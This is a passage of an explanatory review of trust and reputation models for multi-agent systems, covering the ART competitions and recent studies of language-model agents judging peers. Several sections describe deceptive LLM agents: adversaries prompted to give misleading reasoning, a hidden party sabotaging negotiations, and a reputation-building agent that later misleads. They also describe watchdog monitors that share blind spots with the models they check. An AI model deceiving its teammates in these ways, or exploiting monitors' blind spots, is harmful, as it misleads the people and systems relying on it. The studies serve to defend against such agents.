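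The five earlier models made almost no difference at any team size, possibly because trust only influenced each agent's decision to move, work or wait, and was not used directly to assign a task to the agent most likely to complete it. If so, adding a trust score to a learning system does little unless the score affects which agent gets a task.

### The ART competitions

These simulations use different tasks and measures, so their results can't show which trust model is best. Researchers built the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed to compare models under common rules, and ran competitions on it in 2006, 2007 and 2008.

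In an ART game, each agent appraises paintings for clients who pay a fee. The paintings come from ten eras, and an agent knows some eras better than others. It can buy opinions about a painting from its competitors, and for a lower price it can buy information about how reliable those competitors are. The sellers may lie in either case. The agent assigns a weight to each opinion, and the testbed combines them into an appraisal. More accurate appraisers get more clients in the next round, and the agent with the most money at the end wins.

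Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, in *The ART of IAM*, describe the agent that won in 2006. The competition had 17 entries, and the agent, called IAM, finished about 28% ahead of its closest rival in the final. Its trust model estimates how far each competitor's opinions tend to be from the true value, and gives more weight to those with smaller errors. The testbed generates an honest opinion with a typical error, as a fraction of the painting's value, of

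$$s+\frac{0.5}{C}$$

Here $C$ is how much the seller spends on forming the opinion, and $s$ is lower for sellers that know the era better. If $C=5$, a seller with $s=0.1$ has a typical error of 20% and one with $s=0.5$ has a typical error of 60%. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared error, so the better opinion gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1. The agent doesn't know $s$ or $C$ for its competitors, so it starts with 100 equally likely combinations and updates their probabilities after each painting.

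IAM also tests whether a competitor is lying. The least accurate honest seller has a typical error of 150%, so IAM looks for errors too large for even that seller to make by chance. With five opinions and a 1% threshold, a competitor fails the test if its typical error is more than about 260% of a painting's value. A competitor that always reported half the true value would pass, although its large errors would reduce its weight.

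IAM could use this method because its designers knew the testbed's error formula and worked out the possible values of $s$ and $C$ from the rules and software. A has no such formula for translators. The competition tested whole agents, and IAM was designed to spend little as well as to judge opinions, so its victory doesn't measure the quality of the trust model alone. The same research group won again the next year, according to the University of Southampton's *IAM agent repeats trust success in ART competition* (2007).

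Carbo and Molina (2015), in *Evolutionary-inspired approach to compare trust models in agent simulations*, tested whether the winners would stay ahead if others copied them. They replayed each competition with one copy of every agent, or of every finalist for 2006. After each game, they replaced the agent that earned least with another copy of the winner, until the mix of agents settled.

| Competition | Agents per game | Official winner | Final mix |
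|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 5 | IAM | 5 joey |
| 2007 | 16 | IAM2 | 10–11 artgente, 5–6 IAM2 |
| 2008 | 11 | uno2008 | 7–8 connected, 3–4 uno2008 |

No official winner ended up in the majority. In 2006, IAM won the first game, earning 114,753. As soon as the game included two copies of IAM, joey won and an IAM agent came last with 85,299. In 2007, artgente officially finished sixth but did best once the field had become less varied. The agent blizzard officially finished third but was the fourth to be eliminated in the replay.

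The replays for 2007 and 2008 also left out simple dummy agents that had taken part in the competitions. Earnings in the 2007 replay were much lower, which Carbo and Molina attribute to the lack of agents that were easy to cheat. An agent's final balance therefore depends partly on how many naive competitors it can exploit. If most agents in a market used the same successful trust model, the model's advantage might disappear.

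Carbo and Molina claim only that their ranking measures a different ability from the official one, not that it is better. They also note that the games included few trust models and that every agent had the same goal, which is unlikely in a real market. Agents from one year's competition could not run on another year's testbed, so the three winners never competed against each other under the same rules.

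### How far the results carry over

The benefit of trust in these simulations depends largely on how much the designer made the agents differ. The most a truster can gain over random choice on a single kind of task is the best agent's success rate minus the average. In the Merced tests with accurate observers, this limit was 20 to 30 percentage points, and trusters gained 10 to 18 points when trust worked. In Griffiths's grid, the average failure rate under random choice was below 4%, so there was much less to gain. A designer can make trust look valuable by adding more bad agents, and neither study based its mix of agents on measurements of a real market.

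The agents' abilities also usually stay fixed, as the simplest trust models assume. Grillo and colleagues tested a version of their method that used only the last 50 jobs, but it performed almost the same as the version that used the whole record because no robot's ability changed. Their tests therefore couldn't show the main advantage of forgetting old outcomes. In the 2011 study of controls, agents left and new ones arrived, but each agent's abilities stayed the same. The 2008 ART competition, by contrast, let agents' expertise change during a game.

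Feedback is also faster than it would often be in practice. The robots vote on each job before the next auction, and ART agents can learn a painting's true value by the end of the round. In practice, A might not find a mistranslated clause until a dispute arises months later. If the auctioneer in the upper-bound test had to assign the first 50 jobs of each kind before seeing any results, and divided them equally among the three robots, about ten of each kind would fail. The actual test had only five failures per kind of task in all 333 jobs.

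Many of the studies compare trust models with weak baselines or don't measure the benefit of trust at all. In the grid, the baseline believes agents' advertisements, which is easy to beat because the designer made unreliable agents exaggerate. A stronger baseline would try each candidate a few times and then keep the one with the highest success rate, using no other trust model. The tests of TRAVOS measured errors in the trust scores rather than completed tasks, and the sub-delegation study compared ways of sharing blame but didn't include a team that ignored past results.

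A few findings recur across simulations with different designs. In both the grid and the auctions, past outcomes were a better guide than agents' claims when bad agents exaggerated. Trusters that always follow the highest score tend to settle on one agent too early. This happened with the single score in the grid and with the perfect robot that never got a job, although only the second case clearly reduced the team's successes. Dishonest or mistaken reports can also harm a team that uses trust, as they did in the 1999 study, in the tests of TRAVOS before the truster knew its witnesses, and in the auctions with three observers that were always wrong.

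Other findings each depend on a single design. Only Griffiths's grid shows the 30% gain in quality from keeping several scores, and only the 1999 study links benevolence to worse results in unstable conditions. The claim that trust helps larger teams more has the least support, because it did not hold up when the original study was revised.

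## Trust among language-model agents

In most of the simulations, the truster soon learned how each job had gone. If B and C run on language models, A may never find out how well they did, since judging a translation, for example, can take as much skill as producing one. B and C may also make the same mistakes, because models from different companies learn from similar data. But if A is a language model too, it can read their past work as well as look up their scores.

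### Models that make the same mistakes

A truster that can't check an answer can ask several agents and go with the majority. This works well only if the agents err independently. For $N$ voters whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the number of independent votes they amount to:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3 between them, eight attempts by one model are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. A thousand attempts would be equivalent to only about 3.3. Telling each attempt to use a different strategy did not solve the problem.

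Different models share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes and did not do meaningfully better than its best member. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 among trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. A majority vote of three independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

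*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. The shortfall arose partly because the vote weighted weak and strong models equally, which a truster with a record of past outcomes could have corrected. Shared errors mattered more, since 15 independent models with the same average accuracy, 74.5%, would have a correct majority about 98% of the time.

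*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors coincide more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are more accurate. If A picks the highest-scoring agents to back one another up, they may therefore fail together. A also shouldn't score agents by how often they agree, as the robots' pooled estimates did, because a shared mistake would raise the score of every agent that made it.

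### Judging a peer from the text of its past work

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested whether language models use a peer's history when they can read it. A small model saw five past rounds in which one peer was always right and the other always wrong, followed by both peers' answers to a new question. The researchers trained the model to answer correctly, then reversed the peers' roles on the new question only, so that the peer with the good record was wrong. A model that relied on the history should have done very badly. On mathematics problems, with the peers' reasoning shown, one model's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, because it was mostly judging the new answers rather than using the peers' history. Its accuracy fell to 48.7% when both peers were wrong, so it was also easily misled.

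Zhou and colleagues' remedy splits the judgement into two steps. The model first reads only the history and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. It then receives the profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. Without extra training, this raised one small model's accuracy on programming problems from 50.0% to 75.7% when the model received only the peers' answers.

The method helped larger models most when peers were deceptive. In one test, one peer was always right and three gave plausible wrong answers with supporting reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on 90 questions rose from 87.8% without the history to 98.9% with the two-step method. With four ordinary models as peers, its accuracy rose only from 85.6% to 86.7%. The best of those peers was Gemini 3 Flash, which probably knew little that Gemini 3 Pro did not.

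The deceptive test was easy in that the good peer never failed and the others never succeeded, so a truster that knew the past outcomes could have reached 100% by counting them. The history, as Zhou and colleagues define it, contains questions and responses but not the correct answers, so the test shows that a capable model can work out the peers' records for itself when the peers differ this much. Relying on those records is also risky. When the researchers reversed the peers' roles, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash using the two-step method fell by more than 40 percentage points.

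Models can also form trust without anyone giving them a score. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust by how much less an agent pays to check a teammate with a good record than the same model does without memory. The more capable models checked 60% to 85% less, while smaller ones reduced their checking little or not at all. After a failure, trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and failures close together did more lasting damage to trust than the same number spread out.

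### Σ-Mem: a memory of who is right about what

Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep the record in numbers but let a language model decide which questions are alike. The model turns each question into a direction, which is a list of numbers $\phi$ with a total length of 1. Similar questions point in similar directions. Each peer has a matrix $M$ that starts at zero. When the system learns whether the peer's answer was correct, it updates the matrix:

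$$M\leftarrow\gamma M+\eta\,c\,\phi\phi^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, $\gamma$ is the decay factor and $\eta$ is the step size. The peer's score for a new question is $\phi^{\mathsf T}M\phi$, which measures how far past answers have raised or lowered $M$ in that question's direction.

Suppose mathematics questions point along (1, 0) and retrieval questions, which ask for a fact from a set of documents, point along (0, 1). With a decay factor of 0.9 and a step size of 1, a peer's scores change as follows.

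| Event | Mathematics score | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Correct mathematics answer | 1 | 0 |
| Correct mathematics answer | 1.9 | 0 |
| Wrong retrieval answer | 1.71 | −1 |

A question halfway between the two kinds has a score of (1.71 − 1)/2, or about 0.36. In general, the score is a decayed count of successes minus failures, with each outcome weighted by its squared similarity to the new question. It therefore includes evidence from related skills, as partial pooling does. But it isn't divided by the total weight, so one success on a loosely related skill can't produce a top score.

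The table also shows a weakness. The mathematics score fell from 1.9 to 1.71 because the peer answered a retrieval question. Twenty retrieval questions in a row would reduce it to 0.23, even if the peer's mathematical ability had not changed. A truster that rarely gets one kind of task would keep losing its record of which peers do it well.

A second matrix records which peers tend to succeed or fail together. After each question, the system subtracts the group's average result from each peer's result. If the first two of three peers are right and the third is wrong, their results of 1, 1 and −1 become 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The system then multiplies these numbers for each pair of peers and adds the product to that pair's decaying total. The product is 0.44 for the first two peers and −0.89 for either of them with the third. When the system chooses between answers, a positive total for two peers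 lets its confidence in one raise its estimate of the other. If all three peers are wrong, all three numbers are 0 and the question adds nothing to the totals, so the matrix can't be used to detect mistakes that every model makes.

A program can use the first kind of matrix directly, either by sending the question to the peer with the highest score or by adding up the scores behind each answer and choosing the answer with the largest total. In Σ-Mem's main version, the matrices instead adjust the internal activity of a central language model while it judges whether to trust each peer's answer.

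### When the reliable peer changes

Feng and colleagues tested Σ-Mem on 2,685 tasks in mathematics, retrieval and coding, with three small models as peers. They identified the strongest peer on each dataset. To simulate a change in reliability, they took the cases where that peer was right and another was wrong, and swapped the two answers in 50%, 70% or 90% of them. The table gives Σ-Mem's accuracy with the smallest and largest central models, and the accuracy of two simpler methods.

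| Method | No swaps | 50% swapped | 90% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, no memory | 61.0% | 52.9% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with Σ-Mem | 63.9% | 56.4% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no memory | 66.5% | 68.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with Σ-Mem | 71.8% | 66.0% | 77.0% |
| One beta score per peer | 51.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Best fixed peer, known in hindsight | 55.7% | 62.9% | 75.8% |

With 90% of the answers swapped, Σ-Mem raised the smallest model from 46.22% to 71.10%. Without the memory, that model chose the same peer for 1,830 of the 2,685 tasks, long after that peer had stopped being reliable. But the swaps made another peer the best at almost everything, and always using that peer, or keeping one beta score for each peer, did better than the small model with Σ-Mem.

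The memory was more useful before the swaps, when each peer was good at a different kind of task, and every central model with Σ-Mem beat the best fixed peer by 8 to 17 percentage points. The beta score did worse than the best fixed peer, probably because it ignored the kind of task and its decay factor of 0.9 limited it to about ten outcomes. With half the answers swapped, the history predicted the peers' performance poorly, and Σ-Mem lowered the accuracy of four of the five central models.

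On 17,403 questions from six other benchmarks, the gains were smaller. Majority voting had an accuracy of 59.1%, and the best fixed peer 57.5%. Sending each question to the peer with the highest score raised accuracy to about 60.7%, and weighting votes by the scores raised it to about 60.9%. For the two smallest central models, the gain from sending questions to one peer came entirely from BBH, a set of reasoning problems on which one peer got 28.7% right and the others 10.7% and 12.8%. Majority voting did better on the other five benchmarks.

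All these results depend on feedback. Feng and colleagues varied the share of questions for which the system learned the correct result from 5% to 100%, and accuracy rose with the share. Old evidence decayed even after questions without feedback, so with a decay factor of 0.9 and feedback on 5% of questions, the memory would hold the equivalent of only half an outcome on average.

The feedback also covered all three peers on every question, whichever one the system had chosen. A truster that hires one agent at a time would learn much less and need to try different agents. Σ-Mem is meant for cases where the truster can't verify an answer when it has to choose, but someone still has to verify enough answers later.

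### A network that cuts off unreliable agents

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) introduced RAPS, a system in which a language model provides the feedback. Each agent declares what kind of message it can handle, and a broker forwards each new message to suitable agents. A watchdog, which is another call to the language model, judges each message an agent receives. It records 0 if the message is useful and 1 if it finds misbehaviour such as a factual error.

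The agent adds each result to a beta record with decay, in which both the prior and old outcomes lose weight over time. The score estimates how likely the sender is to misbehave. With a decay factor of 0.9, it falls from 0.50 to 0.23 after two good messages, then rises to 0.41 after a bad one. Brokers direct messages away from agents with poor ratings.

An agent can also ask witnesses for their ratings. It compares a witness's estimate with its own and divides the difference by the two estimates' combined standard deviation. If the result is too large, the agent loses trust in the witness. It adds the reports it accepts at reduced weight so that they can't overwhelm its own experience.

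Li and colleagues compared RAPS with other ways of organising five agents, all running on the same commercial model. Across five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, RAPS averaged 90.0%, compared with 88.0% for the next best method and 81.0% for a single plain model. Reputation explains little of this lead, since removing it lowered RAPS's score by 1.3 percentage points on general knowledge, 0.9 on mathematics and 0.8 on programming.

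It mattered far more when the researchers added agents with instructions to give misleading reasoning. The table gives accuracy on the general-knowledge questions.

| Truthful agents | Adversarial agents | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

When three of the five agents were adversaries, reputation raised the team's accuracy by almost 50 percentage points. This prevented the damage from the adversaries, but the team was still only about as accurate as one plain model working alone, which answered 81.7% correctly.

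The Cairn service and the robots' pooled estimates both relied on other agents' reports, and both failed when most agents were dishonest. RAPS still worked with a dishonest majority, probably because each watchdog judged messages for itself, using a model that could answer about four in five of the test questions alone. On harder questions, the watchdog might accept the agents' errors because it uses the same model as they do. The adversaries gave misleading reasoning throughout, so the test did not cover an agent that builds a good reputation before misleading others.

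### Identifying the adversary without acting on it

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested trust in negotiations, where agents can't easily replace an unreliable partner. In its framework, TASMAN, five parties negotiate five issues in a project, each with four options. Each honest party has private priorities and a minimum it will accept. A deal needs four of the five votes, including the proposer's, within 15 rounds. One party secretly wants every negotiation to fail. The same parties play 20 games and carry only their trust scores from one game to the next.

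After each game, the agents rated one another by one of three methods. They counted good and bad behaviour to produce a beta score, filled in a rubric with five measures, or chose their own criteria. Sarker and colleagues focused on two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth game in the main setting, the agents gave the adversary their lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. The beta method was the most consistent, though not the best for either model.

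Accurate scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals with either model. Some agents also received guidance on how to use the scores when they proposed and voted. The table shows the share of games that ended in a deal when all the agents ran on Grok. Hard bargainers are honest agents that hold out for more than their minimum.

| What the agents received | Two hard bargainers | One hard bargainer |
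|---|---|---|
| No scores | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Beta scores | 45.5% | 35.5% |
| Beta scores and guidance | 50.5% | 68.5% |
| Scores fixed at 0.5, and guidance | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Random scores and guidance | 46.5% | 55.5% |

With one hard bargainer, beta scores and guidance together raised the share of games that ended in a deal by 23 percentage points. The gain did not come from better scores, since 66.0% of games ended in a deal when Sarker and colleagues gave agents with guidance the beta scores that other agents had formed without it. Guidance alone does not explain the gain either, because the deal rate was 13 points higher with real scores than with random ones.

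Gemini's agents benefited less, although they identified the adversary more reliably when they chose their own criteria. Their largest gain was 16 percentage points, and adding guidance to the scores did not significantly change their results.

The voting rule explains much of the failure. If the adversary rejects an honest party's proposal, the other three honest parties must all accept it for it to pass. If each independently accepts 60% of the time, the proposal passes 22% of the time. At 80%, it passes 51%. In about 90% of the failed Gemini games with trust scores and two hard bargainers, every honest party could have accepted some proposal that failed because one of them voted against it along with the adversary. That party had usually identified the adversary, but in only 0.8% of cases had it noticed that its own vote would decide the result.

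### Relying on a partner to the right degree

TASMAN's agents had to both form trust and act on it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, also from October 2026, isolates acting on trust by telling the model how its partners behave and what each action costs. Its 324 scenarios include choosing between advisers, assigning jobs and reviewing work. In each, the model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, check or help. Because the rules are complete, the researchers could calculate the best action at every point.

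In 15 of the scenarios, the best first action has a slightly worse immediate payoff but reveals something useful about a partner. The last column of the table shows how often each model chose that action.

| Model | Correct decisions | Scenarios with all three correct | Chose to learn, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 |
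| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 |

In one such scenario, two advisers each suggest a route. Reserving both routes has an expected cost of 1.837, slightly less than the 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, while reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked. Over all three decisions, starting with one route has the lower expected cost, at 8.681 compared with 9.282 for starting with both. Sonnet and Haiku chose both routes.

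Models also bought tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios it was best not to test either partner at the start, but Sonnet bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have changed any later decision, so they would have been useless even if free. In another case, a test that cost 0.30 reduced later expected losses by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it.

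Some models overreacted to the evidence. In 36 pairs of histories, Sonnet changed its decision exactly when it should have, but it chose the best action for both histories in only 86.1% of the pairs. For example, after a partner's success, it switched to a performance contract when the basic contract would have been cheaper. After a failure, it bought a full guarantee when a performance contract would have been enough.

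Poor estimates caused only some of these errors. In 24 of the scenarios, the researchers also gave the models the exact probabilities that the evidence implied. Haiku corrected six of its eight earlier mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six and made three new ones. Because the rules and costs were known, an ordinary program written by the researchers calculated every decision correctly. Real tasks rarely come with complete rules, so the results don't show how well Sol would judge partners whose reliability and costs it had to estimate.

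### Why trust helped in some tests and not in others

A trust score can improve results only if the agents differ in a lasting way. Five honest copies of one model differ mainly by chance and by role, so reputation added about one percentage point to RAPS, similar to the two tasks in 150 it added for DART. The differences are large and lasting when some agents are adversaries that mislead on every question, or when one agent is twice as good as the others at one kind of problem. On AppWorld, where results on different skills were closely correlated, choosing agents by skill brought only a modest gain.

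The truster must also be able to observe the difference. Σ-Mem had an answer key, and the watchdogs in RAPS could answer most of the questions themselves. When A needs a translation from a language it can't read, it has no answer key and can't do the translation itself. B's claims about its own quality can't substitute for either, and C's agreement is weak evidence if B and C use the same model.

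The system then has to act on the score. In RAPS, the broker applies the scores, so messages stop reaching a distrusted agent. In TASMAN, the adversary keeps its vote, and each honest agent decides whether to use the scores. Σ-Mem allows a direct comparison between a program and a central model, because either can use the same kind of memory.

| Who used the memory | Qwen3-0.6B, 90% swapped | Qwen3.5-9B, 50% swapped |
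|---|---|---|
| Program choosing the highest score | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| Central model judging the answers | 71.1% | 66.0% |

The central model's judgement made the choice worse when the model was weak and the history was a good guide, but prevented some of the damage when the model was stronger and the history was misleading. The stronger model scored 68.9% without any memory. A language model that judges translations well should therefore read B's new work before relying on B's old record, especially if B may recently have changed.
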